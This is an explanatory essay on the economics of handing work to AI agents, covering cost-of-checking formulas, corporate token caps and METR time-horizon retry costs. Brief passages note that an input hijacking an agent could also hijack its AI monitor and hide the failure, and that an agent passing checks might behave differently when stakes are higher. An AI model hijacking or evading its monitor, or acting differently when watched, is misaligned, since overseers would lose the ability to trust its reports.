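# Economic and Deliberate Limits on Delegating Work to AI Agents

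## Economic limits, deliberate limits and how to tell them apart

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal, with little or no human input between steps. It might run code, search the web, edit files or send messages, and it receives the result of each action before producing the next. A chatbot that answers a question and stops is not an agent in this sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. Based on evidence from before December 2025, it found that agents were becoming more capable and reliable but still made basic errors that made them less useful in many settings.

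Running an agent costs money. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and the companies that sell access to models generally charge by the token. The price reflects the cost of compute, the computing capacity developers use to train and run models. Compute is limited at any given moment, so even a company with plenty of money has to take chips away from one job to use them for another.

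Tasks with fixed steps and an obvious right answer, such as copying invoice totals into a spreadsheet, are easier to hand over than open-ended tasks, such as finding out why customers are leaving and doing something about it. An open-ended task is one whose steps, and often whose standard of success, nobody has fixed in advance. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework paper from Google DeepMind, makes much the same distinction between "atomic execution", where an agent follows a strict specification, and open-ended delegation, where it has the authority to break up an objective and pursue sub-goals.

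People seem to hold back from giving agents open-ended work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, concludes that people give agents less latitude than the models can handle. The evidence is indirect, since it compares how long agents run in practice with how hard a task they can manage in tests. If the gap is real, it could exist because agents still cost too much or fail too often to be worth using, or because somebody has decided that agents should not do this work, at least not alone. An economic gap closes as agents improve, but a deliberate limit could remain even then.

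### The two kinds of limit

An economic limit is a restriction on delegation that its owner would lift if agents became cheap or reliable enough, with no change in values or rules. A deliberate limit is a restriction that its owner keeps to prevent harm, even when lifting it would be profitable.

The test for telling economic limits from deliberate ones is whether a restriction would remain if agents were free to run and never failed at the tasks people set them, while everyone's values and every rule stayed the same. A firm's monthly cap on spending on coding agents would disappear, because the agents would no longer cost anything. A ban on agents controlling weapons would probably remain. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggested that such a ban might be prudent. Perfect reliability does little to weaken the case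 for it, because a weapon that always does what its owner wants is still a danger to everyone else.

In this thought experiment, a "reliable" agent is one that completes the task its owner set, as far as the owner can measure. A developer might still worry that an agent which passes every check would behave differently when the stakes are higher. A restriction based on that distrust of the measurements would remain in the thought experiment, so it counts as deliberate. If "reliable" also meant that the developer had no such worry, nearly every safety restriction would disappear by definition, and the test could not separate deliberate limits from economic ones.

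The form of a restriction does not show whether it is economic or deliberate. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists four degrees of autonomy, adapted from work by the OECD. In the most restrictive, the system only recommends, and a person decides whether to act. With a "human in the loop", the system proposes an action and takes it only if a person approves. With a "human on the loop", it acts unless a person steps in. In the least restrictive, it acts with no human involvement. A company could choose any of these settings to save money or to protect the public.

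Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) come closer to the distinction in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil and rate each agent on two five-level scales, one for what it can do and one for what it may do. At the third level of permission, the agent acts, but a person approves its actions, or someone can reverse them or limit the damage. At the fourth, it carries out open-ended work without anyone approving the individual steps. The researchers expect most real applications to stay within the first three levels. Their own data-engineering agent scored high on capability, but the company deliberately held it to a lower level of permission based on risk, reversibility and organizational readiness.

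That limit is not necessarily deliberate, despite the adverb. It is economic if the company would raise the level after a year without mistakes, and deliberate if the company would insist on a human supervisor whatever the agent's record. The same test applies to a remark by Tomašev and colleagues that either market costs or the delegator's trust may constrain an agent's autonomy. Trust usually grows with a good record, so many of the limits they attribute to trust would count as economic here.

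### Verifiability and reversibility

The two properties of a task that most affect how far people will delegate it are verifiability and reversibility. Verifiability is how easily and cheaply someone can find out whether the result is right. Tomašev and colleagues say mathematical proofs and formally verified code are easy to verify, because a machine can check them, while open-ended research is hard to verify, because checking it takes expensive human labour. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. For example, drafting an email is reversible, but sending it is not. Zheng and colleagues give a starker contrast from their own industry, between a coding agent that commits changes to a source-control repository, where the old version survives, and an agent that issues commands to a chemical process.

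Most of what agents do now falls on the safe side of that line. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single actions, such as running a command), Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Claude made these classifications, often without seeing the customer's wider system, and close to half the calls came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. We would expect this pattern whether people were starting with jobs where mistakes do little harm or being careful on principle, so the figures alone are not enough to distinguish economic limits from deliberate ones.

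### The delegation sum

To see where an economic limit should fall, it helps to write down what the party that delegates stands to pay. Suppose a person would do a task for h. An agent's run costs c, and it succeeds with probability p. Checking the result costs v, mostly in human time, and the check catches a share d of the failures. When it catches one, a person does the task over, at h. A failure that nobody catches costs L. The expected cost of each way of working is then:

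- By hand: h
- Checked delegation: c + v + (1 − p)[d·h + (1 − d)·L]
- Unchecked delegation: c + (1 − p)·L

The bracket in the second line is the average cost of a failure when someone checks the work. If the check catches the failure, the cost is that of redoing the work; if it does not, the cost is the full loss. Verifiability affects v and d, and reversibility affects L.

Subtracting the third line from the second cancels the run cost c and leaves v − (1 − p)·d·(L − h). Checking is therefore no longer worthwhile once its cost v exceeds (1 − p)·d·(L − h), the chance of a failure that the check would catch times the amount saved by catching it.

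Because c is missing, cheaper tokens do not directly remove the person who checks the result, although they can make it worth giving the task to an agent in the first place. Dropping the check becomes worthwhile only if the agent fails less often, checking becomes more expensive or less effective, or errors matter less.

The table starts from an invented example, with h = $400, c = $12, v = $60, d = 0.9 and L = $2,000, and varies the success rate, the run cost and the cost of an uncaught error.

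| Success rate | Run cost | Uncaught error | By hand | Checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $12 | $2,000 | $400 | **$184** | $412 |
| 80% | $1 | $2,000 | $400 | **$173** | $401 |
| 98% | $12 | $2,000 | $400 | $83 | **$52** |
| 98% | $12 | $20,000 | $400 | **$119** | $412 |
| 80% | $12 | $20,000 | **$400** | $544 | $4,012 |

At 80% success, checked delegation is easily the cheapest option. Cutting the run cost by more than 90% doesn't change the ranking, and even if runs were free, unchecked delegation would only match the cost of working by hand. At 98% success, the check costs more than it saves. If an uncaught error costs $20,000 instead of $2,000, the check is worth paying for again at 98% success, and working by hand becomes the cheapest option at 80%. The check pays for itself when the agent fails more than about 4% of the time if an error costs $2,000, or more than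 about a third of one percent of the time if it costs $20,000.

The invented prices are fairly close to measured ones. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, used 220 tasks that took an expert 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, or $86. GPT-5 produced its attempts at 1/474 of the human cost, less than a dollar each, and expert graders preferred its work to the human's 39% of the time. *GDPval* also calculates the cost of trying the model once, reviewing the result and redoing the job by hand if it falls short, which is the formula for checked delegation with a perfect check (d = 1). Including review and rework reduced the saving from 474-fold to 1.18-fold. With GPT-4o, an older model whose work graders preferred 12.5% of the time, trying the model first cost more than never using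 it.

Those win rates are for models from 2024 and 2025 and are long out of date. The cost ratio is more informative, since the human review cost about a hundred times as much as the run. The tasks also came with a full brief, which open-ended work by definition lacks. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, so that it had to work out what to do and where to look.

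Cheap tokens could make checking cheaper if a second AI system reviewed the first, and this is the most likely way for c to matter after all. But a cheaper check may also be a worse one. Shavit and colleagues pointed out that a malicious input that hijacks an agent could also hijack its AI monitor, so the failure would go unreported. If, in the first row of the table, an AI reviewer cut v from $60 to $5 but caught only half the failures, checked delegation would cost $257, compared with $184 with the slower human reviewer.

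### Older and fuller versions of the sum

Factories faced this problem long before AI. The statistician W. Edwards Deming derived a rule for inspecting incoming parts, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains with Deming's own examples. Under the rule, a factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing the finished product if the part is bad. If the share of defective parts is higher than that ratio, the factory inspects every part; if it is lower, the factory inspects none. A television maker was paying $0.30 to test each circuit. A bad circuit cost $30 to fix, but only 15 in 100,000 were bad, far below the break-even rate of 1 in 100. Testing therefore lost the company $17.76 per set, almost the full cost of the tests. At a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in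 a thousand was wrong, which was enough to justify checking them all.

Deming hoped that better processes would let firms stop inspecting everything. Papadakis, a specialist in industrial inspection, examined several manufacturing cases and found that the rule described practice well and saved money. In several cases, though, the process did not improve enough over a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. So an economic limit can last indefinitely. In the thought experiment, agents become reliable enough, but for some tasks that may not happen.

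Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) built a fuller version for AI in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, in which the worker also chooses how hard to check. In their main model, the worker's best choice is always one of three: do the job by hand, delegate and check, or delegate without checking. The payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best share is either none or all, and a small change in the worker's skill or the AI's can abruptly change which choice is best.

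Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases both with and without an AI's output. The clinician alone matched the expert labels in 44.7% of cases, and the AI alone matched them in 36.8%. With the AI's output, the clinician was about a third faster but matched the labels in only 39.5% of cases. Under the model, these results imply that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The drop in accuracy amounts to two cases, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to fit the model to data, not as validation. Still, it is a reason not to assume a d of 0.9.

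### What the sum leaves out

Some of the omissions are easy to repair. The sum counts all work done by hand as correct, which the clinician's score contradicts. It leaves out checks that reject good work. It also leaves out the effort of writing the brief, and Tomašev and colleagues note that this overhead makes delegation pointless below some level of complexity. The sum also requires a known value of p. Deming's rule holds only for a process in statistical control, so even a firm that does no routine inspection has to keep sampling. An agent whose underlying model changes every few months is unlikely to meet that condition.

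Average failure rates can also mislead. Shavit and colleagues imagine a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time, with a few staff to handle those cases. A rare fault that took down every copy of the chatbot at once would stop the whole business, but the daily failure rate would not have justified paying for more staff.

By far the most serious omission is harm to others. L counts only what an uncaught error costs the party that delegates, but part of the damage may fall on someone else, which economists call an externality. Suppose that the error in the example does $20,000 of damage, of which the firm bears $2,000 and strangers bear the rest. At 98% success, the firm correctly calculates that its expected cost is $52 without the check and $83 with it, so it drops the check. Counting everyone's losses, the expected cost is $412 without the check and $119 with it, so the check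 should stay. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this to happen across a whole economy, with unverified deployment becoming privately rational while society bears the risk. Something similar can happen within a single firm, since Huang and colleagues show that delegation can benefit a worker and harm the employer.

A deliberate limit is a decision to keep a check on an agent despite competitive pressure to drop it. Monitoring adds to the cost of every run, and Shavit and colleagues expected companies to reduce it to undercut one another. They also described a race in which every software firm ships unreviewed code because it believes its rivals do, though each would have preferred to go slower.

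### Mixed cases

A law that makes errors expensive is a deliberate choice by legislators, but it creates an economic limit for the firm that must obey it. The law works by raising L, as in the step from the third row of the table to the fourth. In the thought experiment, agents never fail, so the firm never incurs the penalty and drops its check even though the law is still in place. A law that required a human signature whatever the error rate would create a deliberate limit, because the firm would still need the signature if agents never failed.

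Other safety rules include a condition for relaxing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human approval to the risk and reversibility of each action, and relaxing the requirement as agents demonstrate reliability. A company that follows this advice may keep approvals today even though they lose it money, which makes the limit deliberate for now. But under the same rule the approvals would end once agents proved reliable, with no change in anyone's values, so the limit is economic in the long run.

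The hardest limit to classify in advance is a safety rule that its owner keeps only while doing so requires little sacrifice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example, although it governed building models rather than delegating work to them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) released a new version on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, this version dropped the pledge to pause, and one executive explained that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

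Before that date, anyone reading the pledge would have taken it for a deliberate limit. Then keeping it came to mean losing ground to rivals. The company also gave other reasons, including greater transparency and accountability, and Semafor presents competition as only part of the reasoning, so it would be too strong to say that the pledge had been an economic limit all along. But whether a limit is deliberate depends, by definition, on what the owner does when lifting it would be advantageous, and an outsider cannot observe that until keeping the limit puts the owner at a disadvantage.

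## Spending caps on coding agents

In early 2026, many large companies urged their staff to use AI agents as much as possible. By June, several of them were limiting how much each person could spend on agents. The limits applied mainly to coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which write, run and test software.

Companies ration tokens because an engineer can keep several coding agents busy all day, and the employer pays for every run. The total can be large even though a single attempt in *GDPval* cost much less than an expert's time.

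### From leaderboards to caps

Much of the pressure to use as many tokens as possible, which became known as "tokenmaxxing", came from managers. According to The Star's *Companies push employees to use AI* (2026), Accenture and Coinbase told staff that failing to embrace AI could jeopardise their careers. Landymore (2026) reported in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* that Nvidia's chief executive proposed in March giving engineers tokens worth about half their base salary.

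Meta made AI use a "core expectation" in performance reviews, according to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*. An employee then built a leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", that ranked the 250 heaviest users. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, describes staff competing for titles such as "Token Legend" by having agents do hours of research just to burn tokens. Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in about 30 days, and one person accounted for roughly 280 billion. The leaderboard came down two days after a news site reported on it. In June, Meta told about 6,000 employees that internal AI use was on course to cost billions of dollars in 2026 and that the company would introduce budgets in 2027.

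Uber also ranked its engineers by usage. By April it had spent its entire 2026 AI budget. It then gave every employee a separate limit of $1,500 a month for each agentic coding tool (Lung, 2026, *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*, Bloomberg). Staff can ask for permission to go over.

Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, compares the cap with engineers' pay. An engineer who used two tools up to the limit would cost Uber $36,000 a year in tokens, about 11% of the $330,000 a typical Uber software engineer in the US receives. If pay roughly reflects the value of the work, the tokens would cover their cost once they made the engineer 11% more productive. Uber does not seem to have known what the tools were worth to it, although Willison takes the cap as a hint. The company's chief operating officer said in May that it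 was very hard to connect the usage figures with more useful features for customers.

Walmart gave staff unlimited tokens for Code Puppy, an agent it built in-house for work such as spreadsheets and presentations. After high demand, it switched to a set amount of tokens per employee, according to the Miami Herald's *Walmart caps usage of an AI tool for employees after high demand* (2026).

Huang, Brookhart and Patel spoke to more than 50 companies and found that most had a hard spending cap but disagreed on how high it should be. They give a range from $250 a month to tens of thousands of dollars, although one company's default was slightly below $250.

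| Company | Budget per employee | Arrangements for heavier users |
|---|---|---|
| Travel-technology company | $200 a month for most staff | Up to tens of thousands, by role and seniority |
| Aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 a month | Staff can request more, which they could not always do |
| Cybersecurity company | $800 a month for juniors, $1,600 to $4,000 for seniors | A conversation with the manager, with no cut-off |
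| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 a month | Not stated |
| Large US airline | No standard amount | Each project has a budget based on its expected revenue |

### Why agents use so many tokens

On every round of its loop, an agent sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the files it has read and the error messages it has received. If every round adds k tokens, the nth request contains n·k tokens, and a run of n rounds sends k·n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. For example, a run of 100 rounds that adds 2,000 tokens each time gathers 200,000 tokens but sends 10.1 million. Doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the total sent.

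In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured token use by running eight models on 500 real software problems. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code with several exchanges.

Caching makes the repetition much cheaper because the model company stores the earlier part of the conversation and charges less to read it again. Cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price to read, according to *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026), an Uber engineer's account of the company's costs. Storing it costs 1.25 times the normal price for five minutes, or twice the normal price for an hour. With five-minute storage, the input for the run above would cost the same as 1.24 million tokens at the normal price, about an eighth of the cost without caching. But if the engineer takes a break longer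 than five minutes, the cache expires and the agent has to send everything again at full price. Uber's engineers did this often enough that the company switched their sessions to one-hour storage.

Bai and colleagues found that input accounted for most of the cost of their runs, even with caching. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found a more even split with a newer model, Kimi K3. Output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, because nearly all the input came from the cache. The split depends on each vendor's prices and on how well the cache works.

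Agents can also run up costs by repeating work. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent four times on the same problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and the gap could reach 30-fold. Success rates levelled off after the cheaper runs, while in the expensive ones the agent more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Models also tended to use more tokens on problems that none of them could solve, probably because they could not reliably tell when to give up. All eight models date from 2025, so newer ones may waste less this way.

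Vague instructions raise costs, which matters for open-ended work. When Smékal cut full specifications down to a short description of what the user wanted, the average cost rose by 29.7%, and on one task it more than doubled. The agent solved about as many problems as before. However, the test covered only five tasks, each with tests that defined success. An agent without such tests might waste more money or might stop early with the wrong result.

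Running agents in parallel multiplies these costs. In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike (2026), the co-founder of a start-up, describes finding that the company was spending $10,000 a week on agents, enough to hire "a pretty good engineer". Many of the agents ran in the cloud, where it was easy to start a lot of work at once and hard to notice when some of it was pointless. They uploaded unfinished work about ten times as often as sessions directed by a person, and each upload set off more automated tests and AI reviews. Pike adds that staff at AI labs do not face these costs themselves.

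### Useful spending and waste

Agent runs started only to climb a leaderboard are the clearest waste, since nobody wants the results. Amazon closed its leaderboard after finding that some staff were inventing work for agents to improve their own rank.

More often, the work has a purpose but uses far more tokens than it needs. Medisetty gives several examples from Uber. An agent with more than 100 tools installed loaded 50,000 to 70,000 tokens of tool descriptions into every session, whether or not it used the tools. One database query used 1.4 million tokens when the results went straight into the conversation, and 900 when a short script ran the query and returned a summary. In another test, an agent spent 20 minutes looking for a data table before wrongly concluding that it could not be queried. The same model answered correctly in 38 seconds when it had access to a map of the company's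 data.

Some spending pays for itself. *Our AI agent experience* (Cohen, 2026), an opinion piece against caps written with Joe Mohen, describes a company that was quoted $60,000 for a new website. Three employees who had never built a website made it in three days with AI agents, for a few hundred dollars in tokens. The saving is large even after adding nine days of wages, but opponents of caps chose this anecdote, so it is weak evidence about the average run.

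Nobody seems to have measured how much of total spending is wasted. Pike's experience suggests the share can be large, since the start-up cut its bill steeply within a couple of days and kept most of its speed.

The underlying problem is that the person who starts a run usually does not pay for it. A leaderboard makes this worse by rewarding spending. Even a careful employee may struggle to budget, because the cost of a run is hard to predict. When Bai and colleagues asked models to estimate their own token use in advance, the estimates were consistently too low and correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use. A monthly cap is blunt, but it limits the loss without requiring anyone to judge each run.

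### How many people reach their cap

Huang, Brookhart and Patel think the headlines are overblown. They blame the episodes at Uber and Meta on poor incentives and lax oversight, and say that at many organizations most employees stay well below their limit. They also cite Anthropic's documentation, which puts average spending on Claude Code at $150 to $250 per developer per month. That is at most a sixth of Uber's cap for a single tool.

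Their other evidence comes from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses. Ramp's median customer spends $136 a year per employee on AI, compared with about $7,300 at the 90th percentile and almost $90,000 at the 99th. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the keenest businesses were spending about $7,500 per employee every month. That is one of the more alarming statistics, but it matches Ramp's 99th percentile expressed as a monthly figure.

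SemiAnalysis sells research to investors, and *TokenBudgeting* promotes the firm's paid model of AI companies' revenue, which forecasts strong growth. The firm therefore has a stake in the argument, although investors would presumably also pay to learn that spending was about to collapse. The Ramp figures are averages for whole companies, so they show that most companies spend little on AI, but not that most employees stay below their caps. The second claim rests on SemiAnalysis's own conversations.

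Even if it is right, the caps could still matter. According to Cohen, Accenture found that fewer than 10% of users and workflows accounted for the vast majority of the bill in nearly every deployment it examined. A cap that most employees never notice can limit the few who delegate the most. At the aerospace manufacturer, some of the heaviest users spent their $250 in four days.

### Why bills rose while prices fell

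The price of a token has dropped by more than 90% since 2023, according to an index cited in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026). Yet spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and August 2026. Rogelberg also cites the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved over the year from December 2024 while token consumption grew by 450%. At half the price and 5.5 times the volume, the total bill would be 2.75 times as large.

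Models with different prices per token also differ in ability, and a weaker model may need more tokens to finish the same job. In June 2026, Pike listed Anthropic's Claude Fable at $10 per million tokens and GLM 5.2, a competitive open model, at about $1. A company that moved its easier tasks to the cheaper model could save a lot, but one that always used the best model would miss much of the fall in prices. Pike also warns that a cheap model can spend a long time failing at a task that turns out to be hard.

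Uber's figures come closer to measuring the price of a fixed level of ability, because Medisetty tracked the cost of using one model from February to July. The cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak, and the cost per session fell by 52% from its peak in June. These savings came from using the model more efficiently, so the figures do not measure how quickly the market price of a given ability is falling.

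When a resource becomes cheaper or more efficient to use, people often use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. In the extreme case, the Jevons paradox, the extra use outweighs the saving. William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain's coal consumption had risen sharply even though better steam engines needed less coal for the same work. A token bill rises if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If the price halves, for example, the bill rises only if use more than doubles.

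The rebound effect probably explains only part of the growth in spending. Agents also became more capable, and managers told employees to use them. Large companies also could not get some of the cheapest deals. Willison uses about $1,000 of tokens a month from each of two vendors but pays each only $100, under subscriptions that companies like Uber can no longer buy. The figures from Bain and the token index do not separate these causes, so they cannot show how much use would grow if the price fell again and nothing else changed.

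Falling prices loosen a cap set in dollars. A $1,500 cap buys 150 million tokens at $10 per million and 1.5 billion at $1 per million. But if employees find ten times as many uses for agents, they will reach the cap as quickly as before.

### The caps in autumn 2026

By late August, Uber had replaced its separate budgets for each tool with a single spending tier covering all the coding tools its staff use interactively. Engineers see a running cost on screen and receive alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending. Managers can approve a higher tier. Medisetty says Uber wanted to avoid strict caps. Weekly requests to agents had grown 9.4-fold since February, while total AI spending had been fairly stable since April. The chief technology officer said Uber had managed this "not because we've restricted access", which is hard to reconcile with the cap that Bloomberg reported in June.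 Uber also sent more work to cheaper models, and Mills (2026) reports in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* that trials of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, helped to lower the bill.

Other companies were still introducing or tightening budgets. In October, Apple cut the daily allowance of some engineers from $300 to $200, according to Blake's *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (2026). The lower allowance still comes to about $4,200 in a month of 21 working days. In November, Salesforce set monthly budgets of $100 to $1,000, depending on role, for staff in sales, customer success and services. Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026) reported that a pilot team had stayed under budget.

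On October 1, Accenture started paying $29 a month per person for Claude from a central fund and charging anything above that to a project. Some staff had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month. The company denied that this was a firm limit, and *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) largely accepts the point, since project budgets can cover more. The arrangement also makes commercial sense because more than 65% of Accenture's bookings are fixed-price contracts, where the cost of extra tokens comes out of its own profit.

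### Would the caps survive free tokens?

These limits are mainly economic, and almost none of them would remain if tokens were free. Uber grants exceptions on request, and Accenture lets a project pay for more. The airline goes furthest, increasing its token budget with the revenue it expects from a project. A company trying to prevent harm would have little reason to relax a limit because the work was profitable. The limits also restrict the amount of work people delegate, but not the kind. An Uber engineer with money left in the budget can give an agent a task as open-ended as they like, although such tasks tend to use up the budget faster.

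The aerospace manufacturer is harder to classify. It turned off Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's more expensive models, as unnecessary, seemingly to save money. Its managers also worry that larger budgets would push employees to automate things they think people should do themselves, such as writing emails. If the managers would object to good automated emails even if tokens were free, that part of the limit is not about cost. Huang, Brookhart and Patel call the managers' view naive and do not report what harm, if any, the managers have in mind.

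Some banks and asset managers have no token cap because their employees can use only the AI tools that come with Microsoft's software, and the bill never grows large enough to need one. Free tokens would change little for these employees until their employers gave them access to more capable agents.

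## Long tasks: how often agents fail and what each success costs

People avoid giving an agent a single job that would take a person several days mainly because the agent may fail, and someone may have to spend hours finding out whether it has. Token budgets limit how much work people delegate in a month, but they don't explain this reluctance, since the tokens for such a job usually cost far less than a person's wages.

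### Time horizons

The most widely used measure of the length of tasks agents can complete comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it defines the task's length as the average time taken by the people who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

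METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents typically finish several times faster than people do. The people METR hires know little or nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour horizon is closer to two hours of work by a freelancer or a new hire than by an experienced employee.

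Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 10 minutes. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long a person would need for them (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

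In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

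The growth rate is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain rather than exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were all off by as much as individual people's times typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. In addition, most of the human times in the November update are estimates, so "about a work week" could easily mean half a week or two weeks.

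### The half-life model

A horizon marks one point on a curve, and a company considering a longer task needs to know how quickly success falls off beyond it. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer, modelled on radioactive decay. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every stretch of a task, however far it has already got. To finish a task twice as long, it has to survive the same risk twice, so its chance of success is squared. With a 50% horizon of T, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

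P(success) = 0.5^(t/T)

An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. If it could keep trying and its attempts were independent, it would need an average of 1/P = 2^(t/T) attempts per success, where P is the chance of success on each attempt, t is the task length and T is the agent's horizon.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data, but called the evidence only suggestive. Gus Hamilton then refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

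P(success) = 0.5^((t/T)^κ)

When κ (kappa) equals 1, this is Ord's model. When κ is below 1, an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each later part. Hamilton estimated κ at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. People may have a lower κ because they learn about a task as they do it, while an agent has only its record of earlier steps to work from.

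The two curves fit the available data about equally well, since there are few measurements of very long tasks, where they differ most. On tasks five times as long as the horizon, Ord's model predicts a 3% success rate, and a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.7 predicts 12%. Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right.

METR's 50% and 80% horizons allow a check of the half-life model. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon, or almost four hours for Opus 4.6. The measured share was about 10% for Opus 4.6, and 14% and 18% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were released a few months earlier. So agents fail short tasks more often than the half-life model predicts, as a κ below 1 implies. The check is rough because METR reads both horizons off a curve with a different shape from the half-life model's.

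*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to doubt a steady decay. Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 models and let the data determine how difficulty rises with task length. Tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length.

Even so, a failure rate that falls over time when averaged across many tasks does not prove that agents become steadier as they work. Tasks of the same length differ in how well they suit a model. If each task had its own constant failure rate, the hardest tasks would account for most of the early failures, and the average over all tasks would still look like a Weibull curve. This matters for retries because an agent that is bad at a particular task will probably fail it again.

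### What retries cost

Suppose that a company gives an agent a task, checks the result and starts again from scratch whenever the result is wrong. Assume for now that the half-life model holds, that attempts are independent and that the check catches every failure. The cost ratio r is what an agent's run costs, divided by what a person would cost for the same task. Let s be the cost of one check, also as a share of the person's cost. Each success then costs (r + s) · 2^(t/T) times what the person would. Retries break even with the person when this equals 1:

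t/T = log₂(1/(r + s))

If the cost ratio is 3%, which is close to the best available estimate, and checks take no time, the agent breaks even at about 5 horizons. If each check takes 15% of the person's time, the break-even point drops to about 2.5 horizons, and free compute would raise it only to about 2.7.

The last three columns of the table give the cost of one success as a share of what the person would cost.

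| Task length, in horizons | Success per attempt | Attempts per success | Compute at 3%, free checks | Compute at 3%, checks at 15% | Free compute, checks at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 1.4 | 4% | 25% | 21% |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 6% | 36% | 30% |
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 12% | 72% | 60% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8 | 24% | 144% | 120% |
| 5 | 3% | 32 | 96% | 576% | 480% |

For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the break-even task, at 2.5 horizons, would take a person 30 hours. The agent would need between five and six attempts. Someone would spend four and a half hours checking each one, or about 25 hours in all, and the compute would cost as much as the remaining five hours of wages. Most of the expense would therefore be the time people spend checking.

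Halving the price of compute would raise the break-even point from 2.5 to 2.6 horizons, while halving the cost of a check would raise it to 3.25. Doubling the agent's horizon would double the length of the break-even task, from 30 hours to 60.

The 15% figure for checking is an assumption, and it may be too low. Reviews in *GDPval* cost about 24% as much as the expert's own work, which would lower the break-even point to 1.9 horizons. Hamilton's curve gives higher success rates on long tasks. With a κ of 0.7, the agent breaks even at about 10 horizons when checks are free and at 3.6 when they cost 15%. Free compute raises the second figure only to 4.2, so the cost of checking is still the main limit.

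### Repeated failures and imperfect checks

METR's data contradict the assumption of independent attempts. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have failed all six on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

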